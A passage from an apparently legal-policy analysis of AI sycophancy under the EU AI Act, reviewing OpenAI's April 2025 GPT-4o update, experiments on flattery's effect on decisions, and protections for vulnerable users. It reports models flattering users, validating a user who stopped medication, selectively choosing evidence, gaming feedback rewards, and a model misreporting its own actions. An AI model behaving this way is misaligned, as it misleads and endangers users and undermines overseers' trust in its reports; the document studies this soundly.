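OpenAI updates ChatGPT by trying out many small changes to a model's training separately and then combining them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Existing rewards already covered things like correctness, safety and following the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

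OpenAI had a sensible reason for adding the user-feedback signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But the company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It hasn't published the weights, but invented numbers can illustrate how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up 10% of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.77 to 0.63. If it makes up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though each signal still scores the answers as before.

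The clicks may not fully explain the sycophancy. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and added that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". (A system message, or system prompt, is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first words.) But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated blamed the weight they had given to exchanges that users liked.

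### The decision to release it

OpenAI put new versions through four kinds of checks. Offline evaluations scored the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harmful use by malicious users and the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what they called a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version to compare their clicks, preferences and usage with everyone else's.

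None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI A/B tested several candidate versions of the update on users and that one, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees told them that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The product team had come to treat that return rate as an important measure of success.

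The vibe check went badly. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters the team thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

The company's account and the reporters' account differ here. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, though others felt the model was "slightly off". Both accounts could be accurate if staff discussed sycophancy on Slack but never entered it in the formal test results. An investigator would want to read that channel, starting with the dates of the messages, before believing either account.

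OpenAI's managers then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". They released it because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision the company has since called "the wrong call". The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured user approval, which the update had trained the model to gain.

### What users saw

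OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints about absurd flattery started right away. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law collected more worrying examples. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." These are users' own reports, and some users were clearly trying to provoke the model. But OpenAI itself wrote that the model aimed to please by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions", in ways the company had not intended.

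OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the worst of the sycophancy. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users outside the A/B test had the update for about five days at most.

The previous version, which OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic, although the company described it as "more balanced". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the restored version, a March release known internally as GG. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

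### OpenAI's later changes and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when A/B test results look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and said it would publish the known limitations of every update, however small. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

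There is now some evidence that a model's behaviour can stop its release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model had become worse at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking for permission before acting. Neither fault is sycophancy, but OpenAI had promised to treat behavioural problems of this kind as grounds for holding a model back.

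GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI updated it on 3 October after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* reports a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of the company's standards for people in distress. Stanford psychiatrists working with the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

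Many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had begun testing for sycophancy, but it still faced the commercial pressure that had favoured HH.

OpenAI (2026) retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It said it did so because newer models now offered the warmth people had asked for. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, company officials also said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harmful outcomes difficult to contain. Some of the alleged harm is now the subject of lawsuits.

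### Whether the flattery was "merely incidental"

The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques had applied for nearly twelve weeks when the update came out, and the Commission had published the Guidelines. To use the exception for "merely incidental" behaviour, OpenAI would need to show that the flattery was incidental and that the company had taken appropriate preventive measures.

OpenAI has a decent argument that the flattery was incidental. It had publicly instructed the model, in its Model Spec, not to be sycophantic, and the update did the opposite. Each change had looked beneficial individually, and the problem seems to have appeared only when staff combined them. OpenAI also withdrew the update even though it brought people back more often, which a company trying to hook users with flattery would be unlikely to do. The fault lasted a few days and OpenAI publicly called it a mistake,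 so it looks much more like an accident than a deliberate technique.

OpenAI could also argue that it took precautions. It ran four kinds of checks, and the Guidelines call only for measures that are "feasible and proportionate" against behaviour a provider can reasonably foresee. When the checks failed, OpenAI acted over a weekend and then explained the failure in unusual detail. If a regulator used that explanation as its main evidence, other companies would publish less. This argument is fair when deciding how severely to punish OpenAI, but it has little to do with whether the flattery was incidental.

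If "incidental" means "occasional", which is the more natural reading, the update's flattery was not incidental. It appeared in conversations about business ideas, medication and religion because training had made it part of the model's default manner. A model that gets thumbs-up clicks by flattering people also comes close to the Guidelines' example of a system that "games" human feedback. The quick withdrawal shortened the exposure, but the flattery was no less regular while the update was in use.

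The fact most damaging to OpenAI on preventive measures is probably that it did not run a sycophancy test before releasing the update. OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy and had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". A researcher had warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for them in 2022. Georgetown Law lists two publicly downloadable sets of sycophancy test questions, one from Anthropic and one from Sharma and colleagues. The European Commission expects a chatbot's provider to take preventive measures before putting the system on the market. Running a public test on a nearly finished model would have cost OpenAI very little compared with training it.

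OpenAI might answer that the public tests would have missed the problem. Many of them check whether a model gives up a correct fact, whereas the April update mostly made the model gush over users' plans and feelings. A model could plausibly pass those tests and still fail badly in conversation. This would be a good defence if OpenAI had run the tests and been misled by them, but it is weaker because OpenAI didn't run any, especially since its own testers had noticed the gushing.

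How much those testers' warnings matter depends on which account is right. A remark that a model feels "slightly off" is vague, and a company that held back every update over such remarks would rarely release anything. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had identified sycophancy by name before release. If so, OpenAI had a specific warning from the people best placed to give one, and let the reaction of a small group of users outweigh it. OpenAI could still say that it weighed the evidence honestly and got it wrong, but not that the problem was a surprise.

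The company's precautions only matter if significant harm was reasonably likely, which OpenAI could dispute because the update lasted only a few days. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would have been about 350,000 people in April. That estimate makes it hard to argue that a model which praised people for stopping their medication was unlikely to reach someone who might listen, although it comes from a later period and a different model and doesn't show that the update harmed anyone.

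OpenAI's staff had also worried about dependence on chatbots for years. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher there, said that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was recalling debates in 2020 and 2021 about Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology, so her remark is evidence about the general risk and not about HH. More recently, a study that OpenAI started with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in autumn 2024 found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because troubled people use ChatGPT more, but the finding was still a reason to be careful about treating daily return as a sign that a model was serving people well.

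On this evidence, OpenAI probably could not bring the April update within the exception. A regulator might have an even stronger case about the months that followed. From the end of April until August, GPT-4o remained the default model, in a version descended from one that Altman had publicly called too sycophantic. By then OpenAI had described the problem, named its likely causes and acknowledged the risk to mental health. The case would depend on how much OpenAI reduced the flattery during those months through new training or system prompts, which the public record doesn't show. But OpenAI could not reuse its best arguments about April, which are that the fault was unexpected and that it acted within days.

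### What a developer can foresee since then

Since April 2025, it has been very hard for a developer to defend the claim that sycophancy is just a laboratory finding and that nobody knows whether it matters in a popular product. The claim was already a little weak, but OpenAI, which makes the most widely used assistant, has now explained publicly how a user-feedback signal can make a model more sycophantic and why test users' satisfaction doesn't prove that a model is safe to release. The Guidelines' test for foreseeability is objective, so a developer that never read OpenAI's account is in much the same position as one that did.

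A company can foresee sycophancy even if it avoids thumbs-up data. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models from five families at different stages of training. Dropping a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but it appeared in every version with further training. Most of the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues measured was present before preference training, so even a small company that adapts an open model using only example conversations should expect some.

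Developers can also find out where sycophancy is likely to do damage. Anthropic used an automatic classifier on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to figures quoted by Willison, it found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A company that has measured this can hardly call bad relationship advice unexpected. Its competitors can't easily do so either, since the figures are public and the method isn't unusual.

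Official warnings have further weakened this excuse. Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025) mentions a letter in which 44 state attorneys general pressed AI executives about chatbot harm to children and teenagers. The document also proposes demanding precautions, including independent audits, a named executive responsible for sycophancy, experiments on how memory affects it, and product recalls where a company can't control it. Most of these go beyond what the Guidelines clearly require. Testing for sycophancy before release and giving someone the authority to act on a bad result is a much more modest demand, which OpenAI accepted in May 2025.

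Developers may still not know how strongly two harmless changes will interact, or whether a model has learned a subtler kind of flattery that their tests don't detect. Even when they foresee sycophancy, they may not be able to remove it. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing it would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. A developer that tested its assistant, fixed what it could and watched for problems after release could therefore still rely on the exception if some flattery got through.

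The same knowledge affects businesses that build products on someone else's model. OpenAI planned to remove the chat version of GPT-4o from its developer platform on 16 February 2026, but VentureBeat reported that other versions would remain available. A company that chose one of them for a counselling app would be a provider or deployer in its own right, and under the Guidelines each operator should take the measures it is best placed to take. Because OpenAI had described the fault publicly, the company could not blame OpenAI for failing to warn it.

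## Experiments on what flattery does to people's decisions

To show the material distortion that the AI Act's ban requires, a regulator needs evidence that flattery changes what people decide. Since 2025, researchers have run several randomised experiments on this. Their results seem to conflict, in large part because the teams compared flattery with different things. If one group talks to a flattering assistant and another to a critical one, the criticism may explain part of the difference between them. A neutral assistant is a fairer comparison, and a group with no assistant lets researchers test whether people would have been better off not asking.

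### Flattery after a quarrel

The best-known experiments are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026). The team first found that 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, on average. The 2025 preprint gave 50% and had fewer participants in its experiments. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

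The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. That figure is based only on replies that clearly took a side, which the median model gave for 1,432 of the 6,560 statements.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel adapted from a Reddit post in which the forum had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic assistant for eight turns. Participants in all three experiments rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things.

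In the live conversations, flattery raised people's conviction that they were right by about one point, or 25%, and lowered their willingness to make repairs by half a point, or 10%. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where conviction rose by 43% to 62% and willingness to make repairs fell by 21% to 28%. People also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the assistant 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would come back to it.

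Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that a person had written it. Participants trusted the AI less, but its flattery affected their judgement just as much. Whether the tone was warm or machine-like also made no significant difference to their judgement. The flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described the sycophantic assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest". These results support Krook's doubts about telling users that they are talking to a machine.

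The experiments' closest measure of behaviour is the letters that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel. About 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault in these letters after a non-sycophantic reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. This analysis was exploratory, and writing a letter for a researcher is easier than apologising to the person involved.

The experiments' main weakness is that they had no neutral group. The researchers found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval, so they compared endorsement with disapproval instead. A company could argue that the results only show that criticism makes people apologise. This objection is stronger against the live conversations, which are the more realistic test, because nobody had established who was at fault. It is weaker against the imagined quarrels, because the forum had already blamed the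 user and a disapproving reply was roughly the honest one.

### Political opinions and a number puzzle

Flattery can also harden opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, people discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that was told to validate their views, told to challenge them, or given no special instructions. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. The later experiments added newer models and the topics of abortion, immigration and healthcare.

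Short conversations with the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the challenging chatbot did the opposite. People who talked to the validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They considered it unbiased and the challenging one highly biased.

For a case against a real product, however, the most relevant group is the one whose chatbot had no special instructions, because that chatbot is closest to what companies sell. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) points out that the standard models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments. The evidence fits an unusually sycophantic release, such as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, better than an ordinary assistant.

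The third experiment separated praise from content by having some chatbots supply facts and others only validate or disagree. People's attitudes changed mainly because of the one-sided facts, and they enjoyed the conversation mainly because of the validation. So compliments, the most obvious part of sycophancy, may distort judgement less than the choice of what to mention.

An experiment using a puzzle with a right answer supports the same conclusion. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". After each guess, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 supplied another example. An example such as 8-10-12 fitted both "goes up by two" and the true rule, so the player felt the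 guess was confirmed without learning whether it was right.

When the examples came from a fixed random list, 29.5% of players found the rule. With the default chatbot, which was not told how to choose examples, 5.9% found it, and players' confidence rose about as much as it did with a deliberately sycophantic chatbot. With a chatbot told to praise people enthusiastically but not which examples to give, 11.8% found it. The difference between examples chosen to confirm a guess (8.4%) and examples chosen to contradict it (14.1%) was not statistically significant. The study is therefore much weaker evidence for a difference between confirming and contradicting examples than for one between default chatbots and random examples.

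None of the participants in these experiments made a decision that mattered to them. A firmer view on gun control may never change what someone does, and a wrong answer on the 2-4-6 task doesn't cause serious financial loss.

### Choices with real money

The strongest evidence against the idea that sycophancy distorts decisions comes from the economists Conlon and Schwardmann, who measured choices instead of opinions and included a group without a chatbot. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of thirty, most of which paid real money. In one, people divided money between a savings account and a real investment fund. In another, they decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger.

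People first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone, talked to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or talked to a version instructed to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

If flattery pushes people further the way they were already going, it should widen the gap between those leaning towards a high number and those leaning towards a low one. The researchers therefore calculated:

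change in the gap = (effect of the chat on people leaning high) − (effect on people leaning low)

The ordinary chatbot, which was sycophantic, lowered the choices of people leaning high by 0.113 standard deviations and raised the choices of people leaning low by 0.103, narrowing the gap between the two groups by 0.216. Of 249 specialist researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the gap would widen. On tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot were slightly more accurate than people who decided alone.

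The more sycophantic chatbot changed the gap by −0.033, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. It removed nearly all the benefit of asking a chatbot, but didn't leave people further apart than if they had never asked.

How a court reads this result depends on what it thinks would "otherwise" have happened. A company would compare its assistant with no assistant and say that users ended up no worse off. A regulator would compare it with a less sycophantic assistant and treat the difference of about 0.18 standard deviations between the two chatbots as the distortion. The regulator has the better argument, because the ban is aimed at a technique, and the natural way to find a technique's effect is to remove it and leave everything else in place. A doctor who flatters patients out of necessary treatment can't defend himself by saying that they would have gone untreated if they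 had stayed at home. But if a court chose the company's comparison, this experiment would be good evidence that the average user suffers no distortion.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people learn useful information from the chatbot but discount its advice because they expect it to be agreeable. Consistent with this, people who used AI less than weekly outside the experiment moved less towards each other. The share of supporting arguments predicted choices better than agreement or flattery did, much as one-sided facts did in the political experiments.

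The stakes were small, though, and the conversations lasted four minutes at most. The answers had no bearing on anyone's marriage, health or self-image, areas where the researchers say sycophancy may have stronger effects. The gap appeared to widen in a few tasks, but only one of those results came close to statistical significance. That task asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, so it might be relevant to consumer law, but with thirty tasks, chance alone could easily produce one result like it.

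### Three weeks of flattery

People who confide in an assistant usually do so many times. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant, for three weeks. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations on personal topics that the researchers chose because uncritical support could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three assistants ran on GPT-4o, and a second step removed any leftover validation from the neutral one's replies.

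By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. Their preference for people over the assistant was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 points compared with 5.70). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

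Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group spent about as much time with other people, felt as well understood by them, and reported similar intellectual humility and emotional well-being. Unlike participants in the political experiments, they did not rate themselves significantly further above the average person. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not blame the other party in a conflict more than those who talked to a neutral assistant. That result weakens the most alarming reading of the work by Cheng and colleagues, although blaming the other person more is not quite the same as feeling more in the right.

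The sycophantic group did report stronger intentions to act on the assistant's advice, and a content analysis found that this advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others. Someone who follows such advice for years might behave quite differently from someone who doesn't, but the three-week study was too short to tell. The assistants also had no memory of earlier conversations, which makes this a milder test than one using products that remember their users.

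*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports a three-week sycophancy study that found no significant difference between the sycophantic and balanced groups in how often people brought subjective personal questions to the assistant over time (p = 0.99). Such use rose significantly in the sycophantic group but not in the balanced group. Citing only the rise in the sycophantic group as evidence that sycophancy breeds dependence would misrepresent the study, because the direct comparison does not support that conclusion.

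### How a perfectly rational user can be deluded

Researchers can't ethically try to talk volunteers into a delusion, but they can simulate it. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, wanted to know whether the victim has to be gullible. The team, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulated a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are, and starts out 50% sure. Each round of conversation has four steps:

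1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, such as news headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot mentions one piece. At a fixed rate, which measures how sycophantic it is, it picks whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced and invents evidence if necessary. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
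4. The user updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Since each piece of evidence favours one side by 60 to 40, it multiplies the odds by 1.5. If she has heard n more pieces against vaccines than for them, her belief that they are dangerous is

1.5ⁿ / (1 + 1.5ⁿ)

A surplus of twelve takes her past 99%. The researchers count this as a catastrophic delusional spiral if it happens within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations at each rate of sycophancy.

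An impartial chatbot almost never deludes users. One that is always sycophantic deludes half of them, because it gives them no information about the truth and amplifies whichever opinion they start with. Even a chatbot that is sycophantic only 10% of the time deludes significantly more users than an impartial one. A calculation from the same settings shows that about 31% of users are deluded at a sycophancy rate of 50%. Chandra and colleagues suggest a rate of 50% to 70% as a rough estimate for real models, but they take it from the SycEval benchmark, whose results Gupta and colleagues found to depend heavily on wording. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of how many real users are at risk.

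The researchers then prevented the chatbot from lying but let it choose which true evidence to mention. Sycophancy still deluded people, though fewer of them. If a user says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial chatbot mentions evidence on her side 40% of the time. A sycophantic one has two pieces of evidence to choose from and mentions one on her side whenever it can, which is 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If the chatbot is always sycophantic, once she is more than about 71% sure of the false belief, the next true fact is more likely than not to strengthen it. By the same kind of calculation, about 15% of users end up deluded by a sycophantic chatbot that never says anything false, compared with under 1% for an impartial one.

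The user mistakenly treats a selection as a fair sample. Batista and Griffiths derive a related result for a chatbot that generates examples to fit the user's guess. Each user becomes increasingly certain of her initial guess, but beliefs averaged over many users move no closer to the truth.

This helps explain the legal point that accurate information can mislead. The saver's assistant could have truthfully praised her eye for cameras, the charm of the shop and the growing interest in film photography, and still left her far too confident. *Beyond Accuracy* uses the term "accuracy paradox" for the risk that greater accuracy makes people trust a system more and check it less. A company that reduces hallucinations has therefore not dealt with sycophancy, and a regulator who checks each sentence for falsehoods could miss the distortion completely.

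Warning users helps but doesn't solve the problem either. Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and try to estimate how much. Far fewer of these users were deluded, but sycophancy rates between 10% and 50% still did significant damage. Above 50%, users noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. A truthful sycophant was harder to detect than a lying one, so a company would have difficulty relying on a prominent warning as its defence if its assistant was accurate but moderately sycophantic.

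The model proves that a delusional spiral is possible without stupidity or illness, but a court couldn't use it to estimate how common such spirals are. The simulated user never talks to a doctor, reads a newspaper or closes the app. She also starts undecided, and more users would avoid a spiral if they started with a stronger belief in the truth. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seem to have discounted the chatbot's bias fairly well, at least for small decisions about money.

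### The gap between these effects and material distortion

A judge could fairly conclude that sycophancy clearly changes what people think just after a conversation, but that nobody has yet shown it changing a serious decision in a controlled experiment. Willingness to apologise is a stated intention, and people often don't do what they say they will. The letters are the main exception, but otherwise researchers who looked at what people did found no change in time spent with others and no net push towards people's original leanings.

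Experiments on groups are well suited to showing that a technique is likely to distort behaviour, and the Commission reads the AI Act as requiring only that distortion be likely. The results on apologies would be useful evidence for a regulator, even though they concern intentions rather than actions. The regulator would still have to connect them to significant harm, and a missed apology ordinarily doesn't qualify as significant harm.

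An individual who sues has a harder task, because an average effect doesn't identify the people it changed. A half-point fall in average willingness to make repairs could mean that everyone became slightly more stubborn, or that a few people changed completely. In the letters, about 25 of every 100 people failed to apologise or admit fault after a non-sycophantic reply, and about 50 did after a sycophantic one. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, flattery must have made the difference for at least 25 of those 50. That proportion is right at the "more likely than not" threshold that many civil courts use, but it applies to a letter about a quarrel and to a comparison with a disapproving reply. The much smaller effects in the three-week study would leave an individual well short of the threshold.

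Companies can also point out that many users like being flattered. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three unlabelled assistants, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. If the law protects autonomy, overriding that choice needs a justification. But people chose it mainly because it understood them best and was easy to talk to, and they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The law should respect the choice of someone who knowingly wants comfort, but a person who mistakes comfort for an objective assessment has not chosen to be misled. The experiments suggest that this mistake is common.

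The preference also has limits. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The two findings are compatible, since their ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, whereas the neutral assistant in the other experiment gave no validation at all. People may want flattery only up to a point. If so, a company can't easily argue that its users demanded an extremely sycophantic chatbot.

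### A study that would meet the legal test

A study aimed at the legal question would recruit people who already face an important decision, such as whether to sign a lease, stop a medicine or move their savings. It would record what they intend to do and how sure they are before they consult an assistant. Undecided participants matter most, because an answer could sway them in either direction.

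The researchers would then randomly assign participants to the product as sold, to a version that is equally warm and knowledgeable but doesn't adjust its verdict to please them, or to no assistant. Keeping warmth and knowledge equal is difficult, but if they differed, a company could attribute any difference in results to tone or better information. The main outcome would be the participants' decisions, taken from contracts, pharmacy records or bank statements rather than a questionnaire. The researchers would have to follow people long enough to see whether they lost money or became ill, and would need a large sample, since serious harm is rare even among people who get bad advice.

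No ethics committee would let researchers make an assistant more sycophantic for people who are about to risk their savings. A company could instead leave most users with the current assistant and give a random group a less sycophantic one. OpenAI used the same method, an A/B test, to compare candidate versions of GPT-4o, but here the company would record what users went on to do instead of whether they came back the next day.

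## The EU ban on exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act also bans systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. As under the general ban, the system must materially distort someone's behaviour and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, and no intent is needed. But the regulator doesn't have to identify a manipulative or deceptive technique, so it doesn't matter whether flattery can be "purposeful". The regulator also doesn't have to show that the system appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains in the Guidelines that the people this ban protects already have less capacity to make such decisions and can't defend themselves as other adults might.

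The regulator must instead show that the user's vulnerability comes from one of the three listed sources and that the system exploited it. The change in behaviour must still be substantial. None of the experiments on flattery described earlier focused on children or people with severe mental illness, but the Commission partly makes up for such gaps by recommending a precautionary approach where the evidence is uncertain and the potential harm is significant. It adds that risks acceptable for adults are often unacceptable for children and other vulnerable groups.

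### Who counts as vulnerable

Age is the easiest source of vulnerability to prove. In a hypothetical case, a 14-year-old tells a general-purpose assistant every evening about a falling-out at school. The assistant agrees that her friends are toxic and tells her she is more mature than they are. She stops seeing them, sleeps badly and spends more and more time in the app. The Commission treats anyone under 18 as a child and says that children are particularly prone to forming attachments to AI, which makes them easier to manipulate. One of its examples is a system that simulates human emotional responses and fosters an unhealthy attachment in children, leaving them anxious and dependent. In another, an AI toy gives children digital rewards and "virtual praise" for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture.

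Disability covers long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments that, together with other barriers, hinder people from participating fully in society. Schizophrenia would ordinarily qualify. The Commission's example is a therapeutic chatbot for people with mental disabilities that exploits their limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products, or nudges them into harming themselves or others. A guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, applies the same reasoning to general-purpose assistants that people use for therapy. It points out that Article 5(1)(b) refers to a system's objective or effect and doesn't mention its intended purpose.

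A first episode of psychosis is harder to classify. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved first-episode patients. ("AI psychosis" is a loose label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen while someone is using a chatbot.) Someone in a first episode may recover in weeks or have a lifelong illness, and nobody can tell which at the time the assistant agrees that the neighbours are spying on them. A regulator could argue that an illness can be a long-term impairment before a doctor has diagnosed it. But if the illness turned out to be brief, the person probably had no disability in the Act's sense, and the regulator would have to use Article 5(1)(a).

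The third source of vulnerability is membership of a disadvantaged social or economic group, such as people in extreme poverty or an ethnic minority. People in temporary situations like unemployment or over-indebtedness can also count. The saver who lost €80,000 on her camera shop would not qualify, but a man who asks an assistant whether to take out a fourth loan to repay the other three might. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that some users said they turned to AI because they could not find or afford a professional. That alone doesn't put someone in a protected group, though some of these users presumably belong to one.

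The Commission excludes loneliness from this ban because anyone can be lonely, but says that exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). The exclusion matters a great deal for AI companions. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm that a support group had collected from users, relatives and friends. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, and 56.8% of the reports described social isolation as an outcome. The ban protects a lonely 14-year-old because of her age and may protect a lonely widower if his memory is failing, but it does not protect a 35-year-old whose only vulnerability is loneliness, even if the assistant treats all three the same way.

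### Whether flattering everyone alike is exploitation

Suppose an assistant tells two men that their home-made theories of gravity could change physics. One is an engineer, who laughs and goes to bed. The other has schizophrenia, and he stops taking his medication so that he can work on his theory through the night. Only the second man comes to harm, but the assistant flattered both equally, which raises the question of whether it exploited his illness.

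The company would say that exploiting a weakness means aiming at it, and parts of the Guidelines support this. The Commission gives precedence to Article 5(1)(a) where exploitation works regardless of people's specific vulnerabilities, and reserves Article 5(1)(b) for exploitation that targets a protected group or aims at its vulnerabilities. It also says that an app disabled people can't use doesn't exploit them, because it doesn't specifically target their vulnerabilities. Even its examples of systems that make children dependent involve design features it calls "deliberate", and it distinguishes these from legitimate attempts to keep users engaged.

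But the Commission defines exploitation as "objectively making use of" a vulnerability in a harmful way, which doesn't obviously require targeting. In one of its examples, some of a chatbot's users "happen to be migrants". The chatbot identifies their discontent and, when they ask it questions, pushes them towards extremist views and violence. It exploits them by detecting and using their vulnerability during the conversation, even though nobody built it for migrants.

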